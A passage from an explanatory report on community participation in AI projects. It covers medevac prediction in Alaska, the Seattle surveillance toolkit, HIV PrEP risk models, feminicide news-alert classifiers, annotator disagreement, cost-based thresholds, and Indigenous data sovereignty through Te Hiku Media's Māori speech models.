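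However, a model of which medevacs are "appropriate" could predict either what an experienced doctor would decide or which patients would do worse without the flight. Williams, Weter and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Agreement and Confidence in Rural Alaska Medevac Decisions*, gave 20 doctors in the tribal system the same 20 invented cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the doctors scored 0.97 for clearly critical patients, 0.39 for patients who might need a medevac and 0.12 for cases with special considerations. A model that copied doctors' decisions would therefore learn least about the cases in which a health aide most needs help. The plan to use patients' outcomes is better, but the people making decisions also need to learn those outcomes. Rice, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *High stakes, low information, no roads*, interviewed five people involved in the service and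 found little formal guidance, many unwritten rules and incomplete feedback.

A later paper, *No “Golden Hour” in Alaska*, covers 1,579 medevacs from the village clinics of one tribal health organisation. The median medevac took 4 hours and 22 minutes, and the slowest took about three days. Quicker decisions were not associated with quicker responses, so software that speeds up the decision may not get anyone to hospital sooner. It could still help decide who gets the next aircraft. But if patients care most about the wait, they might prefer more aircraft, or clinics that can treat more people in the village.

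The team interviewed clinicians in the first project and added patients only under the second grant, from a federal programme for AI and health equity. Rice and colleagues call medevacs a clear priority for patients, but do not say how patients expressed this or whether anyone offered them an alternative to a predictive model. Patients therefore joined the interviews after the team had planned its model, although tribal leaders and staff took part earlier. Under the second grant, the team will also test outside models for heart disease and cancer on the tribal system's own data, then adapt them or argue for building its own.

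In 2025 the project was in its third year and had no finished model. The studies from 2026 still describe how medevacs work and prepare for decision-support software. The project is a good example of a community institution choosing a problem that matters locally, but there is no evidence yet that it has helped patients. Comparable projects are hard to find, since a review that Rice and colleagues cite found community involvement in only 0.2 per cent of more than 1,000 publications on AI in health care.

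### Refusing a project or changing its direction

A community that shares control of the goals must be able to reject the proposed use of AI. Wikipedia's editors appear to have done this in part. Many Wikipedia articles are "orphans", which no other article links to, so few readers find them. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reports that discussions with editors led to Wikinsert, a browser extension that colours the sentences where a link might belong, instead of software that adds the missing links by itself. An editor can add the link, rewrite the sentence or ignore the suggestion. Editors also helped define what counted as a good suggestion.

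This is weak evidence of a refusal. The Wikimedia movement already had a strategy of using AI to support volunteers rather than replace them, so the editors may have confirmed a decision that others had made. Elmqvist and colleagues don't report who proposed automation or how anyone rejected it. Their preliminary user study had five editors, all of whom had been involved in developing AI for Wikipedia and were probably less likely than other editors to want no tool at all. People also may not welcome a tool that leaves the final decision to them. The Wikimedia Foundation's Computer-Aided Tagging tool, which suggested tags for images, failed, and The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, covers a study of why.

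Elmqvist and colleagues found a clearer boundary when they tested a prototype with pairs of professional designers. The designers welcomed AI-generated concepts while quickly collecting ideas, but preferred to work without them in later phases, when they relied on their own judgement. The designers limited the tool to one part of the job, which a yes-or-no vote on the whole tool would not have allowed. Tenants might similarly accept housing office software that finds missing documents in an application but refuse software that ranks the applicants.

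In Seattle, community partners changed a project's purpose. A 2017 city law required officials to publish a list of surveillance technologies and report on each one. A working group of community representatives assessed the technologies' effects on race and social justice, and the city council decided whether to approve them. The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had campaigned to strengthen the law and wanted technical help to use it. The branch began working with researchers in 2019, a collaboration described in *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021).

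The researchers' earlier work had convinced them that city officials needed help to recognise algorithms and check them for bias. Their partners, who also included a Japanese American history organisation and a Muslim civil rights group, wanted something organisers and activists could use when confronting those officials, so the team changed its audience. It also cut some of the technical explanation at the partners' request and revised its drafts with three paid panels of activists, including one on the rights of formerly incarcerated people. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which the ACLU of Washington (2020) released that May, contains a flowchart for identifying automated systems, a worksheet for analysing them and questions to ask officials, such as whether the person operating a system receives training in how accurate it is.

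In *Toward Situated Interventions for Algorithmic Equity* (2020), an earlier account of the project, Katell and colleagues conclude that many useful interventions are not technical, and that community organisations gain more from local materials than from ones designed to work everywhere. They also caution that describing a system as biased makes more accurate data look like the solution, and nobody may then ask whether the city should use the system at all. For example, if police face recognition often misidentifies Black people, its developers could collect more photographs until it recognised everyone equally well, but residents who object to being tracked would then be worse off.

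The toolkit's development shows that partners can redirect researchers who are willing to change their plans, though the toolkit is not a machine-learning system and its development doesn't establish that activists have stopped one with it. Redirection becomes much harder after deployment, when opponents may need a public campaign to achieve what a partner with a veto could have achieved earlier in a meeting. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) traces how organisations come to abandon algorithms that people have criticised, and describes owners who discredited or ignored their critics. The critics' success depended on factors such as how much the public knew, how visible the criticism was and what regulators could do.

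### Turning goals into requirements

If the partners decide to build something, they have to tell the developers what it must do. "Treat women with dignity" is a good goal for a shelter, but a programmer can't test for it. A requirement is a statement specific enough that someone can check whether the software meets it. REConnect, a framework by Damian and colleagues, is meant to help teams turn goals into requirements. It draws on 26 community software projects carried out by University of Victoria students in Canada and Nepal between 2022 and 2025. Its three principles are to build trust, create the design together and give users continuing power over the result. Each comes with three practical actions. For example, teams map people with informal influence as well as those with official roles, and test rough prototypes in role-play.

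In the Herluma project, students planned a phone app to help women fleeing violence find a shelter. Women who had been homeless told the students that most of the intended users had no mobile phone, and that a digital trail could lead abusers to the women. The team abandoned the app and built a website where shelter staff could see which shelters had free beds. In rural Nepal, a team had planned an app for blood donors to register themselves, but many people feared that giving blood would weaken them, and few were used to digital tools. Requests for blood now go through local political leaders, who contact donors personally.

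A third team worked with an Inuit community in the Canadian Arctic on an app for teaching Inuvialuktun, a language that only four of the town's roughly 100 families still spoke fluently. Some people wanted to begin teaching quickly, while others worried about incorrect pronunciation. They agreed that language teachers should be able to verify everything in the app.

The tests in the last column of this table are illustrations and do not come from the projects.

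| Concern | Requirement | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| An abuser could trace a woman | Use pseudonyms and unique identifiers | Search the stored records for real names |
| Some shelters serve women at high risk | Let each shelter control what others see | Log in as another shelter and look for hidden details |
| People trust local leaders more than an automatic alert | Send blood requests through those leaders | Send a trial request and see who receives it |
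| Children could learn incorrect pronunciation | Let language teachers verify all content | Check that a teacher can review every recording |

Software can pass the test without meeting the goal. The shelter's records could contain no real names and still identify a woman by her age, her children and the date she arrived. A developer might not notice this, but a shelter worker probably would. Teams in the Victoria programme therefore confirmed specifications with their partners. For projects where AI tools help write the requirements, Damian and colleagues propose that stakeholders also check whether they can trace each part of the design back to something they value.

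Machine learning makes this work harder. A programmer can write an instruction to hide a shelter's address, but a model's behaviour comes largely from its training data, so partners also need requirements about results. The tenants could require that the model not use past evictions, and a developer could check this by reading the list of features. The tenants would need a separate test to find out whether the model still rejected most evicted families because of a related feature, such as frequent changes of address. Martin and colleagues suggest including the community's causal diagrams in the document that specifies what to build. A developer could then use the diagrams to identify which related features to look for.

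Damian and colleagues provide good examples of partners replacing a design, but less evidence that their three principles made the projects succeed. They coordinated the programme, mentored its students, and chose three of the 26 projects for close analysis. They asked representatives of four partner organisations whether the principles matched their experience, and all said yes. One of them warned that without trust, people may "go along to get along". Partners could also do this when researchers ask them to comment on the researchers' own framework.

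### When the funder wants something else

The health software had two official goals, to improve the care of patients with complex needs and to reduce overall costs. Its designers assumed that special programmes for these patients would achieve both. Predicting cost was a poor way to find the sickest patients, but it made more sense for an organisation that wanted to find expensive ones. If a community board had insisted on predicting need, the programme might have filled up with people like Mrs Reed, whose bills could rise once she finally received treatment. An organisation that was funding the programme to save money might then have withdrawn its support.

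Martin and colleagues observe that product development exists to serve the goals of the people who fund and own the product, and that these people's ideas about what causes a problem affect every later decision. Public agencies face a similar pressure. *Data and Technology for Equitable Public Administration* (2025) cites research in which tight budgets led agencies to put economy before equity when they designed or chose tools. Direct evidence about partnerships that openly disagree with their funder is harder to find, perhaps because such projects change quietly or never start.

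The Seattle project mostly avoided the problem because the ACLU was both a partner and a funder. The team could change the toolkit's audience without asking an outside body to approve a new plan. But it could not find the money to publish the toolkit in several languages, as it had wanted. The Alaska team's federal grants support its interest in health equity, but the second grant comes from a programme for AI and machine learning, so it would be of little help if patients concluded that their villages needed more aircraft.

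A partnership can reduce the risk by asking for planning money before it promises a product, or by getting the funder to accept in writing that the work may end without a model. It can also look for a narrower goal that everyone supports. The city may want to spend less time on applications, and the tenants may want fewer families to be turned down over paperwork, so software that finds missing documents could satisfy both. But if the city will pay only for a ranking and the tenants still oppose one, another workshop is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. The association should then be free to withdraw its name and tell its members why.

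## Putting community knowledge into data, labels and models

Once partners agree on what to build, they still have to get the community's knowledge into the software. Suppose a tenant knows that one landlord evicts families every summer to raise the rent. If the city records who the landlord was, the developers could add that information to the housing model as a feature. The partners could also change the labels so that those evictions no longer count as failures to pay. And the developers could use what she knows to decide whose results to check before the city relies on the model. If nobody uses her knowledge, the model will keep rating the landlord's former tenants as bad risks.

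### Features that the records do not hold

Suggesting a feature is probably the easiest technical contribution for a community to make, because it takes no statistical training. The HEROIC team in Louisiana asked for suggestions in the first year of its grant. The grant runs from June 2022 to May 2027, with $870,035 for the first year, according to NIH's *Leveraging Local Health System Electronic Health Record Data to Enhance PrEP Access* (2022). The project focuses on people who use only emergency departments and urgent care, whose records are likely to be sparser than those of patients with a regular doctor.

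*HEalth Record Optimization for Identifying Candidates for HIV PRe-Exposure Prophylaxis* (Clement, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team held focus groups with 18 community advocates and interviewed 12 clinicians between January and March 2023. The project's other account describes 12 members from each of two organisations, which would make 24 advocates. The advocates suggested adding a history of sexual assault and the number of pregnancies. The clinicians suggested hepatitis B, more types of treatment for sexually transmitted infections, time in prison and opiate use. The two lists don't overlap, which is modest evidence that the advocates knew of risks that clinicians would not have mentioned.

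Limits in the data made many of the suggestions hard to use. Focus group members also wanted the model to account for sexual behaviour, stable housing and other signs of a person's economic situation, but Sendak and colleagues found that health records document these poorly. Including the number of pregnancies or the behaviour of a patient's partners was not feasible either. The team had told participants beforehand what the records contained, and thought this made the discussion more productive. It may also have discouraged people from mentioning things they knew the records lacked.

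Sendak and colleagues conclude that participation came too far "downstream". The community organisations did not help design the health information system or decide what data it should collect, so they could only propose features for a database that already existed. Sendak and colleagues want communities to help define the variables and plan how staff collect them in person.

Collecting this information would be slow, because a hospital that began asking patients about their housing today would have no answers for past cases. Suppose it asks 20,000 patients in the first year and one in 500 of them later receives an HIV diagnosis. The developers would have 40 positive cases from which to learn whether housing matters. The hospital would also have to decide who asks, because a patient might tell a nurse she trusts, but not a registration clerk, about a sexual assault, and later modelling cannot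 recover answers that patients were unwilling to give. Community members could contribute a great deal to that decision.

Developers sometimes use a stand-in instead, such as frequent changes of address for unstable housing. This costs little, but it misses people who sleep on friends' sofas and never update their address. Partners who know such people can at least say how common this is.

The focus groups' objection to condensing risk into one number is harder to address by adding features. In an earlier Boston study that Sendak and colleagues review, almost all of the 32 participants, who were men who have sex with men, doubted that a tool used at one point in time could estimate their risk. Their behaviour changed with their relationships, money, drug use and mental health, and their risk also depended on their partners. Updating the estimate more often might help capture changes in behaviour,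 but a patient's record contains little about his partners.

In Louisiana, the objection changed how staff would use the model more than the model itself. The team revised its workflow and implementation plan in response to the focus groups and to clinicians' fear of alarm fatigue, in which staff start to ignore warnings because there are so many. Sendak and colleagues don't list the individual revisions. The system at Parkland Health in Dallas, described in *Association of an HIV-Prediction Model with Uptake of Preexposure Prophylaxis*, gives an idea of the usual arrangement. An alert appears on the doctor's screen when they open a patient's chart.

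The Louisiana team has not yet published results from its model or from the pilot trial promised in the grant, so we don't know whether the suggested features improve the predictions or whether the new workflow leads more people to take PrEP.

### Deciding what counts as a case

Ideally, HEROIC's model would learn from past patients who would have benefited from PrEP, but hospital records don't identify them, so researchers use a substitute. In *Development of a Human Immunodeficiency Virus Risk Prediction Model*, Burns, Pung and colleagues (2023) trained earlier models to predict new HIV diagnoses and found that they worked for women as well as men. However, someone who became infected but was never tested counts as a negative case, and so does someone who avoided infection because PrEP worked.

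A community organisation that offers HIV testing may know which neighbourhoods have gone without it. Developers could then label untested people there as unknown instead of negative. They would lose some data, and the remaining people would be those who seek out tests, but the model would no longer be trained to treat untested people as HIV-negative.

In other projects, the label is a political judgement that community members have already spent years making. Feminicide is the killing of women and girls because of their gender. Official figures are often scant or disputed, so activist groups across the Americas compile their own from news reports. *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) describes how researchers from the Data Against Feminicide project interviewed ten of these groups and designed tools with two of them. The groups were short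 of time and money, and reading about violent deaths every day was affecting their members' mental health.

The resulting system searches online news each day and scores each article on how likely it is to report a feminicide. It groups articles about the same death and emails the results to the activists, who decide whether the case belongs in their records. Because the activists make that decision, a false alert wastes their time but does not put a false case into the database. Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues emphasise in *News as Data for Activists* that the system supports the activists' existing work rather than replacing it.

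One of the partner groups supplied a sample search query and worked with the researchers to find positive and negative examples. Other groups sent more articles. The first English and Spanish models were each trained on about 400 hand-labelled articles. That is a tiny dataset for machine learning, but the people who helped assemble it knew which kinds of articles were relevant.

*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes collecting and labelling data in repeated rounds. Each round targeted the model's weaknesses and gave the partners a chance to question whom the word "feminicide" included. For example, some American groups include Black women killed by police in their records. A newspaper may report such a death as a police shooting without mentioning gender, and a hired annotator who followed the article's wording would probably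 label it negative. Ziems and colleagues point out that annotators usually apply labels while a manager or client decides which values the labels should express, whereas in this project the people who would use the definition helped to set it.

Journalists often leave out a victim's race or Indigenous identity, and often misgender trans people. An activist may know from other sources that a victim was Indigenous and label the article correctly, but if the article doesn't mention the victim's identity, a model can't learn to recognise the case from the text.

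### When people disagree about a label

Some members of the same project later began exploring whether AI could help journalists report on gender-related violence more responsibly. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe how 79 people from 35 countries, including activists, journalists and researchers, labelled harmful and constructive practices in news articles. Participants revised the research team's draft list of practices, adding, for instance, grammar that hides the perpetrator. They also had the task extended to photographs.

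They also disagreed about whether an article should give the exact location of a killing, partly because the norms for documenting crimes differ between jurisdictions. Published guidelines conflict over whether to name victims. Naming a woman can honour her memory in one country, invade her family's privacy in another and break a taboo on naming the dead among some Indigenous peoples. Translation also caused trouble. The English draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, and some participants read it in Spanish as *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse such murders.

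The usual way to settle disagreements between annotators is a majority vote. If seven annotators consider a detail in an article acceptable and three consider it harmful, the article gets the label "acceptable", and the model learns the same thing as if all ten had agreed. This is easy and works well when the three have made a mistake, but it works badly when they come from the one country where the detail would endanger a family.

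Gao and colleagues replaced a trilingual workshop with separate ones in Spanish and English, with small discussion groups arranged by region. The English-speaking participants raised categories such as honour killings and dowry deaths, while the Spanish-speaking ones stressed the legal definitions of feminicide in Latin America. Separating the workshops to address conflicting labels made the labels more meaningful, but fewer people contributed to each set. The Spanish workshop had 31 participants, while the English one had 14 to cover every English-speaking region.

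Complete separation would also leave nothing to share. Gao and colleagues describe working towards a "tactical consensus", in which a group agrees on categories for the task at hand without claiming that they hold everywhere. Reaching one takes discussion, and the team paid participants $60 for a preparatory meeting and a workshop, or $100 if they also led a group. Afterwards, 28 people continued labelling at home, averaging 15.5 articles each for $40 plus a bonus of up to $150. That comes to roughly 430 labelled articles at no more than about $12 each, not counting the researchers' time, a group chat and weekly meetings.

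The money paid for more than labels. Participants noticed that the collection contained few examples of good reporting and looked for some. When the labelling ended, two of them offered to study the disagreements and organise a session about them. An anonymous worker on a labelling platform would have had no reason to do any of this, and probably no way to.

The developers can also keep the disagreement in the data. They could record that 30 per cent of annotators found a detail harmful, and train the model to predict that share. A newspaper could then ask for a warning whenever the predicted share exceeded, say, 20 per cent. But 30 per cent could mean that one community objects strongly or that everybody is slightly unsure, so the developers also need to record who gave which answer, which may identify people when groups are small.

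*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project with 30 community organisations in Montréal to teach an image generator what inclusive public spaces look like. The participants' 634 concepts became six criteria, and people compared pairs of images on these criteria 37,710 times. At a later workshop, residents compared images from the retrained and original models. They preferred the retrained model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100.

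Residents preferred the new model in 70 per cent of the judgements where they expressed a preference, but in only a third of all judgements, because many answers were neutral. A developer could truthfully report either figure. Mushkani argues that developers should treat neutral answers as a reason for further deliberation instead of forcing a choice. Some answers may also have been neutral because the two images looked much the same. In a separate study with 28 residents, structured discussion brought people closer together on some criteria but did not remove the disagreement. Discussing labels before counting them is therefore worthwhile, provided that nobody expects it to resolve every disagreement.

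### What each mistake costs

Under the rule given earlier, the threshold for acting on a prediction is *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm of a false alarm and *M* is the harm of a miss. Community members need to see what a given ratio of *F* to *M* would mean in practice before they help to set it.

In an invented example, a clinic has 10,000 patients. The model gives 100 of them a 60 per cent chance of benefiting from a conversation about PrEP. It gives 200 patients a 30 per cent chance, 400 a 15 per cent chance, 1,000 a 5 per cent chance and the other 8,300 a 1 per cent chance. If these figures are accurate, 313 patients would benefit. In the last column of the table, each needless conversation counts as one unit of harm and each missed patient as nine.

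| Threshold | Conversations | Needless conversations | Patients missed | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 253 | 2,317 |
| 25% | 300 | 180 | 193 | 1,917 |
| 10% | 700 | 520 | 133 | 1,717 |
| 4% | 1,700 | 1,470 | 83 | 2,217 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,687 | 0 | 9,687 |

With these harms, the rule gives a threshold of 10 per cent, and that row has the lowest total. Compared with a threshold of 50 per cent, the clinic would miss 120 fewer patients but hold seven times as many conversations, which at half an hour each would take 350 hours instead of 50. The clinic would still miss 133 patients, because the model can't distinguish them from thousands of others. A lower threshold would find some of them but require many more conversations, whereas a better feature might find them with fewer.

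A staff shortage can also easily undo the agreement by accident. If the clinic has staff for only 300 conversations, it will start with the highest scores and stop after 300, which has the same effect as setting the threshold at 25 per cent. That threshold would be right if a miss were only three times as bad as a false alarm. Partners who negotiate the ratio without discussing staff may therefore end up with a different threshold from the one they agreed on.

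The harm of a false alarm depends partly on who delivers the news. The Louisiana grant includes plans to test two ways of using the same model. In one, study staff and community workers contact people named in a monthly report. In the other, an alert prompts emergency and urgent care staff during a visit. If hearing from a trusted worker halves the harm of a needless conversation, the best threshold falls from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent (0.5 divided by 9.5), so the two approaches should use different thresholds.

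*Empowering Local Communities Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a system that residents and researchers built to find industrial smoke in video. Residents described how smoke behaves, and engineers turned those descriptions into features by hand. Residents also chose which parts of the picture to analyse. They preferred high precision (most alerts are right) to high recall (the system finds most of the smoke) because they wanted to identify severe violations quickly. A false accusation could damage their case against a factory, whereas they will have other chances to catch a factory that pollutes often.

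The same article warns that people who already suspect a factory may be more likely to collect evidence against it, and to report smells when pollution is high. A model trained on their reports could learn when residents were worried as well as when the air was bad. It would help to ask some residents to report at fixed times, whether or not they smell anything, though this is tedious work for volunteers.

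Another way to use local knowledge is to write it as a rule that runs alongside the model. In a pilot at three community health centres that Sendak and colleagues review, the system flagged patients who scored above the model's threshold or met clinicians' traditional criteria for HIV risk. This produced more false alarms, but the researchers believed that clinicians would trust the tool more. A community partner could add a rule in the same way, without waiting for developers to retrain the model. The extra alarms take up staff time, so partners should check how many real cases the rule finds that the model misses.

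This arithmetic assumes that the scores are real probabilities. The feminicide system keeps articles that score at least 0.75 unless someone changes the setting. If the scores were real probabilities, that setting would treat a false alert as three times as bad as a missed article, which seems an odd choice for activists who want to record every death. But a score depends on the mix of articles in the training data. If half of those articles reported feminicides and only one in 100 does so in the daily news, a score of 0.75 corresponds to a real probability of about 3 per cent, and the same setting would treat a miss as about 33 times as bad as a false alert.

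Partners can't be expected to notice this from the scores alone. They can ask the developers to check what share of the cases that scored about 10 per cent turned out to be positive. If it is far from one in ten, the developers should correct the scores before anyone negotiates a threshold.

### Testing the model on the people it could fail

The first English feminicide model seemed to perform well in laboratory tests, with Dogan reporting 81 per cent accuracy and 93 per cent recall on 74 articles held out of training. With so few articles, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 71 to 88 per cent. The recall figure is even less certain because it depends only on the articles that reported a feminicide.

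Seven groups then used the tools for eight weeks in 2021. In weekly surveys, they rated their agreement that the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing that week, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also met the researchers halfway through and at the end.

| What the group recorded | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
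| Black women killed by police | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in a region (four groups) | 3.86 |

The groups that recorded all feminicides found several cases a week through the alerts, including some they would otherwise have missed. The other three groups sometimes received no relevant articles, or so many irrelevant ones that the system wasted their time. Dogan concludes that participatory methods cannot fully prevent such failures. However, the pilot revealed the failure, which the laboratory test had not.

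An overall score can hide a model's poor performance on one group. Suppose a test contains 100 feminicides, of which 10 are killings of Indigenous women, and the model finds 88 of the other 90 but only 5 of the 10. Its recall is 93 per cent overall but 50 per cent for Indigenous women. Community partners often know before the developers do which groups to worry about, and they can insist on separate results for those groups.

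Separate results need enough cases to be informative. If a model finds 16 of 20 killings in a test, its measured recall is 80 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 58 to 92 per cent. Halving that range would take about four times as many cases. In a small community, collecting them could take years. Activists would also have to read more accounts of violent deaths, which is the burden the tools were supposed to reduce.

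The feminicide team made better use of a small sample by dividing the task between two models. It trained the first on all the articles to recognise police violence, and the second only on articles about police violence to distinguish feminicides from other cases. The system combines the two scores. If it multiplied them, for example, an article that scored 0.9 on the first model and 0.8 on the second would get 0.72. The first model can use plentiful data, so the scarce examples are needed only for the distinction that matters to the group. However, this approach requires another set of labels and another model to maintain for each group.

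Bhargava and colleagues report that, in initial evaluations, the specialised models returned a much higher share of relevant articles than the general one. This is evidence of better precision, but nobody can measure recall properly in daily use because no complete list of killings exists to compare with the alerts. The team used numerical tests, qualitative review and the partners' own judgement, which seems right when no single measure is adequate. However, the favourable reports come from the team that built the system and from groups that chose to use it, and the researchers did not run a controlled comparison with the activists' old methods.

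When Bhargava and colleagues described the system, 26 groups were using its alerts and it was processing about 100,000 stories a day. For one American group, it searched roughly 15,000 stories daily and passed on fewer than 1 per cent. The group's founder reported finding 38 cases in one week, some from sources she had never seen. An Argentine group valued the system for easing the emotional burden as much as for saving time.

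Testing translation is a different problem, because only speakers of a language can tell whether a translation sounds right. When Masakhane, the network of African language researchers and speakers, began, many of its languages had little translated text, and much of that was religious. A model can do well on more religious text and still translate a news report or a conversation badly. Automatic scores also compare a translation with a reference version, so they may penalise a good sentence that uses different words. In the network's 2020 work, speakers therefore judged translations themselves for about a third of the languages. Members have since built datasets for other tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in news articles, because the translation work had given them the skills to label and test data in their own languages.

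For some of the feminicide groups, the largest gap is in the articles the system receives, which even a perfect classifier could not fix. Newspapers report fewer killings of Black and Indigenous women, and some of the outlets that do cover them publish through Facebook, text-message groups or PDF files that the system cannot collect. Activists who record these deaths rely heavily on social media. When a death never appears in the collected articles, the groups still depend on someone who knew the woman, or knew of her, to tell them about it.

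## Ownership, control and upkeep after deployment

The activists who receive feminicide alerts decide which cases enter their records, but researchers built the system that finds the articles. If the system stopped working, the activists would keep their databases and go back to searching the news by hand. "Ownership" of a system can mean at least four powers, and a community may have one without the others.

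| Power | What its holder decides | What secures it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the data | Who may see, copy or delete the records | Servers the community controls, or an agreement to return and delete data | A trained model keeps what it learned from deleted files |
| Licensing the model | Who may use it, and for what | A licence or a contract for access | It may not bind people who never agreed to it |
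| Changing or stopping the system | When to update it or switch it off | A veto in a contract, charter or law, and the passwords to act on it | The holder lacks the staff to carry out the decision |
| Sharing in the gains | Who gets money, jobs or services | Wages, royalties or a benefit-sharing agreement | The project makes nothing to share |

Suppose the tenants' association lends the city its eviction survey to train the housing model and later asks for it back. The city can delete every file, but the model will still reflect the survey until somebody retrains it without those answers. The agreement would therefore have to require retraining as well as deletion.

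How people access a model also affects how much a licence can achieve. If the association lets others download a copy, it can sue someone who misuses the copy but can't take it back. If users have to send their data to a model on the association's server, the association can cut them off the same day. But it then has to keep the server running, which is a lot of work for a group of volunteers.

### Indigenous data sovereignty and the CARE principles

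Indigenous peoples have thought hard about who should have these powers, partly because outsiders have often collected their knowledge without consent. Data sovereignty is a people's right to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them. Rice and colleagues describe it as a right of each Native nation. Under its second grant, the Alaska project is setting up a body within the tribal health system to advise on AI governance. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) connects data sovereignty to Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which covers control over cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and the intellectual property in them.

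Privacy law mostly protects individuals. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, Kukutai (2024) points out that this approach has limits when companies can draw conclusions about whole groups. For example, many Māori consider family trees sacred, but a woman who agrees to publish hers also publishes her cousins' without their consent. The Māori company Āhau therefore offers software that encrypts such records and stores them on the family's own devices or on a computer that belongs to the kinship group, and the company keeps no copy.

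The best-known statement of what data sovereignty requires is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published in 2019. The name stands for four principles:

- **Collective benefit.** Indigenous peoples should gain from the data, for example through better services or better decisions by their own governments.
- **Authority to control.** They should govern data about their people, lands and knowledge.
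- **Responsibility.** Anyone who works with the data should be able to show how the work supports Indigenous peoples' self-determination.
- **Ethics.** Indigenous peoples' rights and well-being should come first at every stage, including later reuse.

CARE complements an older set of principles called FAIR, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR helps researchers share data, but it doesn't address who should benefit. Even if a collection of recorded speech meets all four principles, a company could use it to build a product that the speakers have to pay for.

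A team can endorse CARE without giving anyone a right to sue if it fails to follow the principles. Some communities attach digital labels to archives and biological samples to state their conditions of use. Kukutai considers these labels helpful to institutions that want to do the right thing, but they are not legally enforceable either. New Zealand also has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy.

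Communities can gain from data they don't hold. During the COVID-19 pandemic, New Zealand's tribes used a platform called Te Whata to see Māori vaccination rates, which helped them choose which neighbourhoods to visit. However, government agencies supplied most of the platform's data and could presumably stop doing so.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five iwi (tribes), has gone further than most organisations in combining the four powers. It began in 1990 as a Māori-language radio station and recorded elders who were native speakers. The government had suppressed the language for decades. In 2013 elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that directed the station towards digital technology. So they had agreed on the purpose, keeping the region's language alive, years before anyone proposed a model.

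The station turned to speech recognition because its staff had digitised thousands of hours of recordings and found transcribing them by hand too slow. In 2018 Te Hiku won government funding to teach computers Māori. It also ran a competition that year to gather recordings of people speaking the language, according to The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine. The magazine's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku builds its models only from material that people contributed with full consent, and that the contributors retain ownership. Te Hiku calls itself the data's *kaitiaki*, or guardian, and credits its success in gathering recordings to the trust it had built with Māori communities.

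Te Hiku also tries to keep outside companies from acquiring rights in the recordings. According to its 2022 article, anyone who uploaded material to Google's services gave Google the right to create derivative works from it, which might include training software to sell. Te Hiku launched its own online archive in 2014, and it later built a transcription tool, Kaituhi, so that it no longer had to rely on other companies' programs. This probably protects the recordings better than a large company's promise would, because the company never receives them.

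Outsiders can still use the speech tools on Te Hiku's terms, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another's functions. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* offers access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. Kukutai reports that these users must sign a legally binding agreement not to use the tools for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building their own collections of Māori text and speech. The licence departs from the open-source practice of letting anyone use a tool for any purpose, on the grounds that most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from open tools.

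Who becomes the guardian of a recording depends on which Te Hiku Media product is used. With Kaituhi, whoever submitted the recording remains its guardian. With Rongo, a pronunciation app, recordings stay on the user's phone unless the user shares them. When a user shares a recording, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recording, the model's scores for it and the user's progress in the app. The user is trusting Te Hiku Media to make later decisions about the recording, which is reasonable only if Te Hiku Media remains answerable to its community.

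An episode with a new version of the speech model shows what this can mean in practice. Developers usually judge such models by their word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as the team changed the model's design and increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. One new version scored better than its predecessor but made spelling mistakes that mattered to the region's speakers. Many of them pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

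As with the feminicide models, an overall score can hide poor results for one group, and it can improve while that group's results get worse. Suppose a test has 1,000 words, 50 of them in the regional pronunciation. The old model gets 150 words wrong, 5 of them regional, and the new one gets 120 wrong, 30 of them regional. The overall error rate falls from 15 to 12 per cent, while the rate for the regional words rises from 10 to 60 per cent.

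Te Hiku's language specialists rejected the new version, so the team held it back. It also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that mark tense, but the specialists tolerated this because the sentences were still grammatical. The engineers suspected that adding 930 hours of English recordings had caused the model to write "h" wherever the sound occurred. They added about 90 hours of Māori speech with a lot of regional variation and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the problem, and the overall error rate fell again.

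The language specialists could stop the release because they worked at Te Hiku. Its data-science project had 11 people, nine of them Indigenous, and two or three language specialists went through the results with three or four engineers. An advisory board that meets twice a year would probably have seen only that the average had improved.

This arrangement still depends on public money. A government ministry funds Papa Reo, Te Hiku's seven-year project to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Te Hiku's guardianship also raises a question of representation, because the organisation answers to five tribes but the language belongs to all Māori. A speaker from another region might disagree with Te Hiku about which errors are acceptable.

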